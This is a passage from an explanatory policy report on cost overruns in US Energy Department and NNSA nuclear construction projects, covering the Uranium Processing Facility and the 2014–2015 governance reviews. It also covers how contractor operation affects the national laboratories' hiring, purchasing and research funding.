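The department's rules for managing projects cover most buildings and equipment expected to cost more than $50 million. A project begins with a statement of need, which must describe a missing capability, not a particular building. Officials compare ways of meeting the need, choose one and approve a rough cost range. The contractor then works out the design and a firmer estimate. A senior official approves the scope, cost and completion date as the project's baseline, which is the department's commitment to Congress. Construction can normally start after that approval. A final approval comes when the building is ready to operate.

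The deputy energy secretary approves projects costing $750 million or more. An under secretary approves those between $100 million and $750 million, and at the NNSA that under secretary is the agency's administrator. Less senior officials at headquarters approve cheaper projects.

The baseline already includes money for the contractor's mistakes and for events outside its control, such as a budget cut. A project that exceeds its baseline has therefore used up that money too. Officials must then cancel the project or approve a new baseline, and a project that meets its third baseline may look well managed even though it exceeded the first two. GAO avoids this problem by subtracting the original baseline from the current estimate, but its method leaves out any increase before the original baseline was set.

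### The $4.8 billion overrun

GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) covers 28 major NNSA projects, each expected to cost at least $100 million and together more than $30 billion. For the 16 projects with baselines, the combined overrun grew from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, about a third of what the NNSA originally approved for them. Their delays, added together, grew from 9 years to 30.

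Some of the projects show how widely the results vary:

| Project | Original baseline | Overrun | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Processing Facility, main building | $4,732 million | $2,718 million (57%) | 73 months |
| Uranium Processing Facility, salvage building | $1,180 million | $1,070 million (91%) | 73 months |
| X-ray machine for plutonium experiments, Nevada | $1,800 million | $391 million (22%) | 32 months |
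| Tunnels and utilities for the same experiments | $560 million | $270 million (48%) | 35 months |
| Uranium furnace system, Y-12 | $108 million | $105 million (97%) | 51 months |
| Smaller security perimeter, Y-12 | $160 million | $105 million (66%) | 33 months |

The two uranium buildings account for almost 80 percent of the total overrun. The overrun on the other 14 projects is about $1 billion, or 12 percent of their baselines. That figure includes six projects that showed no overrun, but it was too early to call them successes. The NNSA was already revising the baselines of three, and the other three had only just begun to report results. The remaining eight were 31 percent over budget on average.

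GAO's total leaves out even larger increases. The NNSA is designing a plant at the Savannah River Site to make plutonium pits. Its preliminary estimate was between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion. GAO reported in July 2026 that the agency's budget request for fiscal year 2027 put the cost at up to $25 billion. The increase over the top of the original range could thus be $14 billion, nearly three times the official overrun on all 16 projects combined. If officials approve a baseline of $25 billion, none of that increase will count as an overrun. The estimate for a lithium plant at Y-12 has risen from at most $1.5 billion to possibly more than $6 billion, and the NNSA plans to make that plant smaller.

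GAO's $4.8 billion figure also excludes the NNSA's supercomputers, which the department buys under separate rules that let it settle some requirements later. The figure is therefore not evidence of how well the agency buys computing.

### The Uranium Processing Facility

In 2004 the NNSA began planning a single modern building at Y-12 to replace four old ones where workers process uranium for weapons and naval reactors. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) and GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) trace the estimates:

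| Year | Estimated cost | Status of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion | One building to replace four |
| 2007 | $1.4 billion to $3.5 billion | Higher labor costs and more contingency |
| 2010 | $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion | Refined estimate |
| 2012 | $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion | Much of the work deferred |
| 2018 | $6.5 billion | First baseline, for a set of smaller buildings |
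| 2024 | $10.35 billion | New baseline |

In 2012, after the Army Corps of Engineers challenged its figures, the NNSA greatly reduced the scope of the facility without changing the cost estimate. It decided to leave laboratory work, machining and weapons assembly in buildings from 1951, 1956 and 1969 for at least another 20 years.

Two months later the contractor found that the roof was 13 feet too low for the equipment. Raising it and delaying construction added about $540 million to the cost. Government Executive's *Contractors Slammed for Uranium Project's Ballooning Expense* (2013) reports that GAO blamed the lead design firm for failing to coordinate four subcontractors. The contractor's mistake was basic and had little to do with the hazards of uranium, though the government also missed it.

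*Rising cost of the Uranium Processing Facility in the United States* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2013) reports that Pentagon analysts expected a much higher cost of $10 billion to $12 billion, and up to $19 billion in the worst case. The NNSA responded with a cheaper design of three smaller buildings, which it thought it could complete for $6.5 billion. The smaller project now costs as much as the Pentagon analysts expected the original design to cost, though inflation since 2013 explains some of this.

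The NNSA approved the baseline in March 2018. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) notes that GAO still considered the project on schedule in 2020. But by January 2023 the NNSA was analyzing why it had gone wrong. The agency found that the operator of Y-12, Consolidated Nuclear Security, had forecast costs badly and changed its plans so often that the changes hid its performance. It had also left incentives and penalties out of important subcontracts, and suppliers delivered late. The operator then told the NNSA about the overruns too late for the yearly budget request, so the project ran short of money and was delayed further.

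In its analysis, the NNSA also blamed poor oversight of the contractor and unreliable data. Some causes were outside the operator's control, including the pandemic and a decline among the few suppliers able to meet nuclear quality standards. The agency doesn't say how much each cause added to the cost, so it is impossible to calculate the operator's share.

The NNSA now expects to finish construction in January 2032 and begin full operations in 2034, eight years later than planned. Until then it must keep using a 1945 building that does not meet modern safety codes for earthquakes or high winds. The operator estimates that keeping this building safe until 2035 will cost about $463 million, which is not part of the official overrun. The NNSA has also paused another uranium project at Y-12 because overruns at the site used up that project's money.

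### The abandoned fuel plant at Savannah River

In 1997 the department began a project to turn surplus weapons plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium that nuclear power plants can burn. The project followed the same pattern as the uranium facility, but it went so badly that the government abandoned the fuel plant before finishing it.

GAO's 2015 assessment, *Department of Energy's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration*, describes the plant while it was still under construction. The department had forecast that the cost would rise by $2.9 billion, to about $7.7 billion, and that completion would be delayed by three years. Since the project began, the cost estimate had risen by more than $6.3 billion, from what must have been less than $1.4 billion, and completion had slipped by about 15 years, to 2019.

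The NNSA had not analyzed the root causes of these increases, so it had little basis to expect the next estimate to be better and no lessons to apply to its other projects. GAO also found that the agency's estimates for the wider plutonium disposal program were not fully reliable.

The department gave up on a similarly troubled project at Los Alamos at a much earlier stage. Its estimate for a plutonium research complex rose from at most $975 million in 2005 to as much as $5.8 billion in 2010. In 2014 the department canceled the main nuclear building, which was still being designed, and decided to renovate existing buildings instead, for a total of $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion. The cancellation wasted design work, but at Savannah River the government had already paid for years of construction. The more the government has spent on a project, the harder it is to stop, even though only the remaining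 cost should matter.

GAO's $4.8 billion total also excludes abandoned plants, because it covers only current projects. The NNSA's record since the 1990s is therefore worse than that total suggests.

### The High-Risk List

GAO keeps a High-Risk List of the federal activities most exposed to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement. It added the Energy Department's contract management in 1990 because of inadequate oversight of contractors. The listing attracts attention from Congress, but it carries no fine and does not stop a project. To get off the list, an agency has to satisfy five criteria: committed leaders, enough capable people and money, a plan that addresses the causes, monitoring of whether the plan works, and actual progress.

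In 2009 GAO removed the Office of Science from the list, leaving the NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up old nuclear sites. In 2013 it narrowed the listing again, to contracts and projects of $750 million or more, because smaller ones had improved. But by 2015 the department met only one of the five criteria, leadership commitment. GAO complained that the department kept announcing reforms, declaring them successful and then announcing more.

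The NNSA's position was little better in February 2025, when it met the same criterion and partly met the other four. The improvement in smaller projects does not seem to have lasted either. Seven of the ten NNSA projects that were late or over budget in June 2025 had baselines below $750 million.

The cleanup office's figures are larger and less reliable. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (March 2026) reports that since 2022, costs had risen by more than $2 billion for the office's most expensive construction and demolition projects and by about $75 billion for its most expensive continuing work. The office could not fully explain the increases. Its officials said that estimates given to Congress had already included them, so the $75 billion may not all be new. The office expects the remaining cleanup to cost more than half a trillion dollars.

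The department has been slow to examine its own part in these failures. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2024) compared five of the office's projects. Only one was ahead of schedule and under budget, and its contractor provided consistently reliable data. When the office analyzed why another project failed, it did not mention that it had hired an inexperienced contractor and supervised it too little.

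### Why the Office of Science did better

The Office of Science uses the same kind of management and operating contract as the NNSA, yet by 2008 GAO had found that most of the office's projects were within budget and on schedule. The contract alone therefore can't explain the NNSA's overruns.

GAO partly credits the office's frequent peer reviews, in which experts from outside a project question its design, cost and management. The reviews helped the office find problems before they became expensive. But in 2011 the department reported holding such reviews more often elsewhere too, and its rules now require them at least once a year for major projects under construction. The Uranium Processing Facility still overran, so peer review is probably useful but not enough to prevent overruns.

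The Office of Science also has easier things to build, including particle accelerators, computing centers and new utilities. Accelerators are complex, but they don't need sealed production lines for plutonium or guards to prevent the theft of enough uranium for a bomb. ENR's *GAO Finds Mounting Costs, Years-Long Delays Across NNSA Nuclear Projects*, an article in an engineering trade magazine, cites congressional staff who said that construction inside the most secure nuclear areas costs four to six times as much as outside. This is a rough estimate from anonymous sources, and it doesn't measure overruns, since even a very expensive building can finish on budget if the original estimate was realistic.

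Project size probably matters as well. In January 2026 the Office of Science's laboratories had 38 active projects that would cost at most $440 million each on average, while the NNSA had 37 that would average about $1.1 billion. Peer reviewers may also be easier to find for an accelerator, which several laboratories have built, than for a uranium processing plant, which few people have ever designed.

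Some evidence suggests that unstable requirements hurt the NNSA. It expected to spend $370 million on a training center for the new pit plant, then asked for equipment that closely copied the plant's own. The estimate rose above $2 billion. In August 2025 the agency dropped some of these requirements, which cut the cost significantly. The NNSA made both decisions, though the contractor's poor performance had also added to the cost. It is hard to tell whether the Office of Science changes requirements less often without a similar history of its designs.

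The sponsor's ability to manage projects is the least certain explanation. GAO judged in 2015 that the department lacked the people and resources to fix its contract problems in cleanup and at the NNSA. A congressional staff member told ENR that the NNSA lacked the expertise to plan such large projects. The Office of Science may owe some of its better record to better managers, but its projects are also easier to manage.

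### Fewer approvals and fewer reviews

In March 2025 the energy secretary ordered changes meant to make construction faster and cheaper. Officials would be able to delegate approval of projects costing up to $300 million, up from $50 million. For projects between $300 million and $1 billion, the department would require independent reviews only at certain approval points. The rules for larger projects would stay the same.

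The Office of Science has gone furthest, giving laboratory directors the power to approve the main steps of 20 projects at nine laboratories. These directors work for the contractor that runs the laboratory, so the contractor now approves its own projects. The office argues that federal officials were rechecking documents the directors had already checked. It can take the power back if a project goes badly.

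The NNSA refused to let contractors give such approvals because its lawyers advised that this is a government function. But in September 2025 it got permission to limit some independent reviews to those required by law. As of March 2026 the Energy Department had put the formal revision of its rules on hold, although its offices were already acting on the secretary's order.

According to GAO, the changes could affect 66 of 80 active projects at the laboratories and weapons sites. Officials said the covered projects would no longer have to undergo yearly peer reviews, because those reviews are not tied to an approval point. GAO credits the reviews with helping the Office of Science. The law would still require independent cost estimates for projects above $100 million, and officials could still ask for other reviews.

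GAO's auditors accepted that the changes might save time and money, but warned that they could weaken federal oversight and let problems go unnoticed for longer. They thought it was too early to judge the results, and mainly criticized the department for not setting goals or measures to assess whether the changes had worked. The department agreed to compare streamlined projects with similar traditional ones by September 2027.

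That comparison will need care because the delegated projects were more likely to succeed anyway. The Office of Science kept control of eight smaller projects for reasons that included poor performance, unclear scope and nuclear hazards. Fifteen of the 20 delegated projects had already started construction, so federal officials had approved their baselines before the change. Delegation may well be sensible for a new office building at a well-run laboratory, but success there would be little evidence that it would work for a uranium plant.

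### Contractor operation or nuclear construction?

The best comparison between nuclear and non-nuclear construction is within the Uranium Processing Facility project. The operator and construction company responsible for its two nuclear buildings also built a facility to supply water and acid and store chemicals. They finished that facility in September 2025, slightly ahead of schedule, for about $176 million, 26 percent over its original baseline. The nuclear buildings are 57 and 91 percent over their baselines and six years late. Nuclear work seems to have made a large difference, though the nuclear buildings are also much bigger. The new security perimeter at Y-12 involves no uranium processing but is still 66 percent over budget, partly because a subcontractor defaulted and the initial planning was poor. Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a laser, also went far over its first estimate.

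Abolishing the management and operating contract would not solve the problem either. The cleanup office told GAO in 2026 that it had no active projects under such contracts, and its costs have risen too. It still uses contractors, so its record doesn't show how civil servants would do. But GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), a second report from July, found that the office's costs generally grew least under agreements that put more of the risk on the contractor. This may be partly because contractors accept such risk only when the work is well defined. For a plant that nobody has built before, they would either refuse or charge a great deal.

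Nuclear requirements and poor early estimates therefore probably explain more of the overruns than contractor operation does. The available figures don't show exactly how much each contributed, or what the same projects would have cost under federal managers. Contractor operation does make late reporting worse, because the operator usually learns of an overrun first but has little reason to report it quickly when the government pays for it. At Y-12, the operator failed to give the NNSA proper warning about both the uranium buildings and the security perimeter.

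The contractor's yearly fee is a weak check on cost overruns. The NNSA made construction a separate goal in its evaluations for fiscal year 2025, but at Los Alamos little money depended on that goal. A sponsor that wants earlier warnings needs its own staff who can tell when an estimate is wrong. In 2013 the Energy Department found that fewer than 5 percent of its federal employees were responsible for administering contracts and other commitments worth over 90 percent of its budget.

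## What the reviews of 2014 and 2015 found

Complaints about late warnings from operators and poor oversight by officials were common long before the latest overruns at Y-12. Congress ordered two outside reviews, one of the nuclear weapons complex and one of all 17 national laboratories. Both groups of reviewers concluded that the laboratories and the government no longer trusted each other.

### Who the reviewers were

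Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had led US Strategic Command, chaired the panel on the weapons complex. Congress asked them how the government should change the way it runs the complex. Schneider and Jacobson (2014) report in *Governance Panel to Congress* that lawmakers had told the panel that "changes at the margins are not a solution". Congress had evidently decided before the panel began that something was badly wrong.

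Congress wanted the commission led by TJ Glauthier and Jared Cohon to answer broader questions: whether the laboratories duplicated each other's work, whether their overhead was too high and how the Energy Department's oversight affected them. The president's science advisers drew up a list of possible members, according to Glauthier and Cohon's *Testimony* (2016).

| | Augustine and Mies panel | Glauthier and Cohon commission |
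|---|---|---|
| Final report | November 2014 | October 2015 |
| Members | 12 | 9 |
| Visits | Numerous weapons sites | All 17 laboratories |
| Testimony | Dozens of expert witnesses | 85 witnesses at public meetings, plus interviews at over 100 offices |
| Main recommendations | 19 | 36 |

Each group was unanimous, and the two largely agreed with each other. But Augustine and Glauthier sat on both, so the agreement is less impressive than it would be if the groups had been independent. Both groups also relied heavily on testimony, which is good evidence of how people at the laboratories and in the government saw each other, but weaker evidence of how much the government's controls cost or how many accidents they prevented.

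Neither group thought the laboratories were failing at science. Augustine (2016), in *Prepared Statement by Co-Chairman Mr. Norman Augustine*, told a House subcommittee that the nuclear deterrent was still sound but that its management was not as good as its engineering. Glauthier and colleagues judged that the laboratories were doing high-quality research without excessive duplication.

### How mistrust feeds on itself

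The commission described a relationship in which each side's behavior gave the other a reason to behave worse. A laboratory might report an emerging problem late, start a new program quietly, or talk to Congress without telling the department. Officials would then stop trusting what the laboratory told them and add milestones, spending limits and rules about how to do the work. The laboratory's managers would have less freedom and more reason to keep the next problem to themselves.

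After several well-known failures in safety, security and construction, Congress made the loop worse by tightening its control of the department's budget. The department passed the restrictions on to the laboratories.

Glauthier and colleagues said there was "fault on both sides" between the laboratories and the government, and the record supports them. Sandia's managers campaigned privately to keep their operator, and federal overseers made scientists get approval to buy office supplies.

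The commission found better relations between laboratories and their overseers at several sites under the Office of Science. It singled out Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest, where relations had improved greatly over the previous ten years. These laboratories have the same kind of contract as the weapons laboratories, so contractor operation does not inevitably destroy trust. But much of the Office of Science's work is neither secret nor especially dangerous, so its officials risk less by trusting a laboratory.

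In a 2022 internal review that the Department of Energy published, NNSA staff gave a somewhat different explanation of the controls. They wrote that cost had been "an overriding concern" and that the agency had responded with cost controls, award fees and detailed program controls. Both explanations can be true, because cost overruns give officials good reason to distrust the people who promised to avoid them. But if cost was the main reason for the controls, more openness may not be enough to persuade officials to remove them.

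### The separate agency

Congress passed the law creating the NNSA in 1999, after the security scandals at Los Alamos, and the agency began work in 2000. Lawmakers complained at the time that the Energy Department ignored internal warnings about security until a scandal broke, then announced reforms and soon returned to "business as usual" (quoted in Tabirian 2016, *Lawmakers Revisit Advisory Panel Recommendation to Integrate NNSA Into DOE*). Representative Mac Thornberry, who helped create the agency, said it was meant to protect the weapons program from parts of the department that were getting in its way.

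The resulting compromise gave the NNSA its own administrator and staff but kept it inside the department, where it answers to the energy secretary.

In March 2014 Augustine and Mies told Congress that this "NNSA experiment" had failed, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014). Mies later explained why in *Prepared Statement by Co-Chairman, Admiral Richard Mies*. Nuclear weapons took up over 40 percent of the department's budget, and the secretary had to certify to the president every year that they were safe and would work. No secretary could be expected to give up control of something so important and risky. The department and the NNSA therefore ended up with overlapping headquarters staffs and confused lines of authority. Mies complained that too many people could stop essential work, and that those responsible for it were often overruled.

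The panel wanted Congress to replace the NNSA with an Office of Nuclear Security inside the department. The secretary would set policy, and a director serving for at least six years would have full authority to carry it out, including by accepting risks. The department would eliminate the duplicate staffs and be renamed the Department of Energy and Nuclear Security to show how much the weapons mission mattered.

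The panel also considered making the agency fully independent, which Augustine called a "very inferior second-best option". An independent agency would have had clearer authority but no cabinet secretary to speak for it.

Thornberry did not want to return to the structure of the 1990s, which he remembered as a dysfunctional bureaucracy that could not reform itself. He also doubted that any structure would work without the president's attention. Augustine and Mies themselves said that the fundamental problems were more cultural than organizational, and Mies thought Congress had been naive to expect a new agency to solve them. The same objection applies to the panel's proposal to replace that agency with a new office, although the panel also recommended many other changes.

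Congress has kept the NNSA. A government that put a special AI agency inside an existing department could have the same difficulty, because the minister would be blamed for a disaster and so would want to keep control.

### Freedom in exchange for openness

The commission's main proposal was that the laboratories tell the department what they planned to do and that the department, in exchange, let them do it without interfering.

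Each year the department and the laboratory would agree on an operating plan of fewer than ten pages, covering the laboratory's main work and funding, its goals and milestones, its work for other agencies and companies, and its priorities for buildings. The laboratory could then act as it saw fit within the plan, but would have to discuss any new opportunity outside it. Glauthier and colleagues insisted that this not become "an extensive new planning process". That was a reasonable worry, since the department already had ten-year plans and yearly evaluation plans.

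The plan would do more to reduce secrecy about new programs than secrecy about problems. A manager who reports an overrun early may still face more controls. The commission wanted the department to match its response to the seriousness of the failure and to punish only the laboratory responsible. The department would give well-run laboratories more freedom and set more frequent milestones for negligent ones until they improved. This would encourage honesty only if officials treated managers who admit problems much better than those who hide them.

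Both groups wanted to reduce routine paperwork and abandon award fees. The 2014 panel wanted the NNSA to use contract extensions as the main reward instead. The commission also wanted to let laboratories follow ordinary federal, state and industry standards for work that was not nuclear, highly hazardous or classified.

The commission also recommended that federal officials and laboratory staff spend time working in each other's offices. The department had discouraged laboratory staff from taking assignments in Washington after its inspector general criticized the cost, but the commission thought the benefits far outweighed it. This seems plausible, because officials who have worked at a laboratory should be better at telling a real problem from a harmless one.

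### The department's response

The Energy Department replied in February 2016. The energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, agreed that oversight had become "increasingly transactional", by which he meant that officials were focusing on individual approvals and requirements instead of the mission (Ambrose, 2016, *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs*). He listed steps he had already taken, but the department did not accept or reject each recommendation.

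The department and the commission disagreed about who should check whether the reforms happened. The commission wanted a permanent body to do this and suggested placing it at the National Academy of Sciences or under the president's science advisers. The department preferred the secretary's advisory board, but Glauthier and Cohon worried that the board would not be independent enough. The board had suggested a committee of three of the department's under secretaries, which would have been even less independent because its members would have been judging their own work.

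In its *Task Force comments on the Final Report of the Commission* (2016), the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board broadly endorsed the commission's report but made two useful criticisms, that the commission had set no timetable and that it had not compared the existing arrangement with very different ones. The commission had explained how contractor operation should work when both sides behave well, but had not considered whether another arrangement would depend less on their good behavior.

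### What had changed by 2020

Congress arranged outside monitoring of the weapons complex. From 2016 to 2020, a joint panel of the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration tracked the NNSA's reforms and visited all three weapons laboratories and most of the other sites.

The tracking panel's final report, the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), describes relations between the NNSA and its contractors as "less adversarial and tending toward more trust". The Department of Energy and the NNSA had also clarified who was responsible for what, and their overlapping staffs caused far less trouble. The panel therefore advised Congress not to restructure the NNSA, because the disruption would outweigh the likely benefit. The 2014 panel may have been right about the problem but wrong that solving it required a new law.

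It is hard to say how much had improved, because most of the evidence came from interviews. The NNSA's 2016 reform plan had no baselines for measuring progress. People had complained for years about "burdensome" practices, but the tracking panel found in 2017 that neither the NNSA nor its contractors had defined the term or listed the practices. A government survey did show that federal employees became more engaged in their work between 2015 and 2019, but the NNSA had only about 1,900 federal employees, while its contractors had more than 55,000.

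A new administrator also took over in February 2018, around the time of a nuclear policy review that led to more work, staff and money for the weapons complex. The National Academies thought these changes had probably improved morale. Some of the improvement credited to the reforms may therefore have come from the larger budget.

The benefits were also greatest for people near the top. In 2019, members of the tracking panel spoke to more than 90 scientists and engineers at the weapons laboratories and found them under strain from short-term demands and administrative work. The laboratories' leaders may not have fully realized this. The panel called the progress "fragile" and worried that it depended on a few senior people. The NNSA had already gone through four periods without a confirmed administrator, averaging 247 days each.

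The tracking panel said better reviews had led to redesigns of the Uranium Processing Facility and the plutonium project at Los Alamos, saving billions of dollars. The uranium facility has since gone far over budget, so much of its share of the savings may have disappeared.

### Reviews since 2020

The commission wanted parent organizations to be more involved, but NNSA's internal review of 2022 concluded that contractors got no "lasting benefit" from them, according to Defense Daily's *Ditch Award Fees For Prime Contractors; M&O Parent Cos. of Little Help*. Caltech's help after the Psyche delay suggests that a parent can be useful, so the benefit probably depends on the parent.

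ExecutiveGov (2025) describes an audit of 15 reforms that the NNSA proposed in the 2022 review. The NNSA was therefore still working on its management more than a decade after Augustine and Mies called the experiment a failure.

The commission recommended more freedom for laboratories that earned it. The department has loosened its controls on construction, which apply to a portfolio of more than $65 billion according to the website Legis1, but the new rules depend mainly on a project's cost. The Office of Science came closer to the commission's idea when it kept control of some poorly performing projects.

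### Why so many reports changed so little

Both groups of reviewers counted about 50 earlier studies, many with similar conclusions. Mies admitted there was "little new" in his panel's report, and the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board called the commission's work "a thorough recitation of a well-told story".

The reviewers mostly blamed a lack of follow-through. Mies said the department needed a formal process for judging recommendations, finding the causes of problems and ensuring that changes last. The advisory board thought bureaucratic interests would greatly delay even good proposals unless the secretary intervened directly. But secretaries leave, and their successors may have other priorities.

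Many of the recommendations were also too vague for anyone to know whether officials had carried them out. A narrow complaint is easier to follow up than a call for a new culture. The National Academies' *Report 4 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2020) records the resolution of one such complaint, about a provision in a spending law that had created extra administrative work.

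Officials and managers probably also have little incentive to act on the advice, even when they agree with it, because they would be taking a personal risk for a benefit that mostly goes to others. An official who removes a control gets little credit if nothing goes wrong and a lot of blame if something does. A laboratory manager who reports a problem early faces immediate scrutiny, while one who waits may be able to fix it first.

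Another possibility is that some of the advice was wrong. The fifty similar reports are weaker evidence than fifty independent reports would be, because later reviewers read the earlier reports and some people served on more than one review.

### Whether the reviewers' ties matter

Many of the reviewers had worked with the organizations they were reviewing. Nuclear Watch New Mexico complained in December 2014 that Mies and two other members of his panel, Ellen Tauscher and Michael Anastasio, sat on the boards of the companies that ran Los Alamos and Livermore. Franklin Miller sat on the board of Sandia's operator, and Heather Wilson had been a paid consultant to Sandia and Los Alamos. Including Augustine, half of the panel's 12 members had such ties.

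The other reviews had similar ties. The director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory served on the commission. The National Academies' *Report 1 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* lists among the tracking panel's members in 2017 a retiree from Livermore and Paul Fleury, who had served on the commission. The Energy Department also paid for the tracking panel's study.

Some ties are unavoidable, because few people understand nuclear weapons laboratories without having worked for or with them. The reviewers were also willing to criticize the laboratories. But many of their remedies would suit contractors, who would face fewer inspections, earn longer contracts, and receive a fee that did not depend on a grade. None of the first 25 of the commission's 36 recommendations makes the laboratories solely responsible for a change, and only four make them jointly responsible with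 the department. This is partly because the department writes most of the rules, but the imbalance is still surprising if both sides were at fault.

Nuclear Watch thought the problem was too little oversight. It noted that shortly before the waste drum burst, the NNSA had cut its yearly evaluation plan for Los Alamos from 89 pages to nine and made the targets vaguer. The length of a plan is a poor measure of oversight, and Nuclear Watch opposes much of the weapons program. Augustine instead cited the same accident, along with the break-in at Y-12, as evidence that responsibilities were too complicated.

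Both could be right. In both cases the government had plenty of procedures, but nobody who knew enough about the work questioned the paperwork.

The reviewers' diagnosis is more convincing than their remedy, partly because GAO, which has no contracts to protect, has also found late reporting and unreliable data. Officials could require fewer routine approvals and keep independent project reviews, but they would need enough technical knowledge to notice when a laboratory was hiding something.

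## Whether contractor operation keeps private-sector speed

Supporters of contractor operation say it lets a laboratory work nearly as fast as a private company. Speed is hard to measure directly, but outsiders can check four things it depends on: how easily the laboratory can hire and pay people, buy what it needs, start new research, and get permission to operate. In all four, laboratories have less freedom in practice than their contracts allow.

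### Hiring and pay

In the early 1990s a committee considered whether the Army should hand its research laboratory, which civil servants ran, to a contractor. The National Academies' *GOCO ARL Option* reports the committee's view that a contractor could hire, dismiss and reassign people freely within its budget, and could set high salaries without waiting for approval. A cost study for the committee put the average pay of contractors' scientists and engineers at $70,000, a third more than the $52,700 the government paid. The committee cared less about the average than about the freedom to pay a few outstanding people very well, because new technology often depends on them.

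Hiring was still a main difference twenty years later. Howieson, Clavin and Sedenberg (2013), in *Federal Security Laboratory Governance Panels*, asked laboratory directors and officials to compare the roughly 80 federal laboratories that work on national security, more than half of which the government runs itself. Government-run laboratories had to follow federal hiring rules, while contractors' staff faced fewer restrictions and could sometimes consult for industry or join start-ups. But in the 1990s Congress had let the defense secretary try special personnel rules at some of the military's own laboratories, which shows that a government can loosen civil service rules without hiring a contractor.

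Federal rules have also applied to the contractors' staff. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, held a conference in 2010 that later became a scandal. The White House budget office responded in 2012 by limiting conference spending across the government. The Energy Department passed the limits on to its laboratories because they spent public money, though none of them had caused the scandal. Glauthier and colleagues heard complaints about the limits at every laboratory they visited. Many scientists had stopped submitting papers to conferences because they might not get permission to attend. The department relaxed the limits in August 2015.

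Contractor status makes the clearest difference in hiring, but it doesn't solve every staffing problem. A security clearance can take a year or longer whoever the employer is, so the weapons laboratories need unclassified work for new recruits to do while they wait. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory is free from federal pay scales, but private space companies still hired away its engineers.

### Purchasing

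The Army committee complained that the federal purchasing system could delay even minor purchases with months of paperwork, and it expected a contractor to avoid this. But contractor employees at the weapons laboratories have needed approval to buy office supplies.

The department's rules can hinder the laboratories' work, for example in construction. Glauthier and colleagues found that some of the department's building standards were older than the industry standards on the same subject. A subcontractor trained to the newer standard could therefore do good work and still put the laboratory technically in breach of its contract.

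The department wrote many of these requirements after critics inside and outside the government complained of poor management by a few contractors, but it applied them to every laboratory. It was in a weak position to resist the critics because it reimburses the laboratories' costs and has to answer for any waste.

The effect on cost is uncertain. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Fox News that a building can cost a laboratory 60 percent more than it would cost a business across the street. He got the figure from laboratory leaders, who wanted fewer rules. Reiner Friedel, a program manager at Los Alamos, estimated in a letter to the 2015 commission (CRENEL) that a sponsor paid about 3.2 times a mid-level researcher's salary at Los Alamos, compared with about twice the salary at five leading universities. The letter appears in the commission's *Summary of Written Public Comments*. The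 difference includes benefits and security as well as paperwork, so it doesn't show how much the rules cost.

### Starting new research

A laboratory's money arrives already divided into small amounts for particular purposes. In fiscal year 2014 Congress passed a single appropriation for nuclear weapons, but the law split it into 70 lines. The NNSA divided those lines into 321 program codes, and distributing the money among the sites divided it again. Glauthier and colleagues give the figures for several programs:

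| Fiscal year 2014 funding | Lines set in law | Program codes | Separate amounts at individual sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70 | 321 | 1,278 |
| Office of Science | 26 | 253 | 1,054 |
| Energy efficiency and renewable energy | 18 | 84 | 553 |

A manager with a promising idea can't simply take money from a less promising project. The NNSA could move up to $5 million or 10 percent of the funding, whichever was less, between the main categories that Congress controlled. A larger transfer needed approval from Congress, which the agency said took three to six months. The limits were tighter when the government was running on temporary funding because Congress had not passed a budget. Officials gave an example in which a change in the law had raised the number of controlled categories from 30 to more than 300.

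Congress tightened its control of the budget after well-known failures in security, safety and project management. But legislators also want a say in what public money is spent on, regardless of who spends it. The Office of Science had better relations with its laboratories than the weapons program did and still used almost as many budget codes, so mistrust can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the splitting was the department's own choice. In 2014 its renewable energy office told program managers to fund half as many laboratory projects, each twice as large, with one milestone a quarter. The office still decided every 12 to 18 months whether to continue each project.

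Laboratories can also do research for other agencies, but they need the department's approval. Customers complained that a small job usually went through the same lengthy process as one worth millions of dollars.

### Money for the laboratories' own ideas

The main exception to these controls is laboratory-directed research and development, the share of its budget that a laboratory may spend on ideas from its own researchers. It is the only research money the laboratory's director controls. Congress first authorized it in 1954 and limits its size.

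The limit is harder to interpret than it looks, because it matters whether the projects have to pay overhead, their share of the laboratory's general running costs. Before fiscal year 2006 they did not. Since then they have, so part of the money goes to overhead and not to research. Glauthier and colleagues worked out the effect for a laboratory whose overhead adds 80 percent to the direct cost of research:

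| Limit | Set aside from each $1 million | Left for research |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent, no overhead (before 2006) | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 8 percent, with overhead (from 2006) | $80,000 | about $45,000 |
| 6 percent, with overhead (from 2014) | $60,000 | about $33,000 |

The nominal limit was the same in 2014 as before 2006, but it allowed little more than half as much research because it now included overhead. In 2015 Congress also applied the 6 percent limit to each program separately, which gave the laboratories less discretion. The commission wanted Congress to return to 6 percent without overhead or set a limit of about 10 percent with it.

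The best-known results are impressive, but they are success stories chosen after the fact. At Lawrence Berkeley, projects costing $484,000 laid the groundwork for a $250 million bioenergy institute and a $500 million contract from BP, though winning a large contract is not itself a scientific result. The weapons laboratories used the same kind of funding for early work on the Human Genome Project. The evidence on recruitment is more systematic. Around 2010, this funding supported more than half of the postdoctoral researchers at each weapons laboratory. About three-quarters of those at Sandia and Livermore, and half at Los Alamos, went on to permanent jobs there.

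The department reviews each of these projects at both the site office and headquarters. The commission disliked this in principle, but the laboratories said the reviews were not burdensome. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of delay, because a quick, predictable approval does little harm. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), a new version of the rules for these funds, promises directors "broad flexibility" in running the program.

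### Permission to operate

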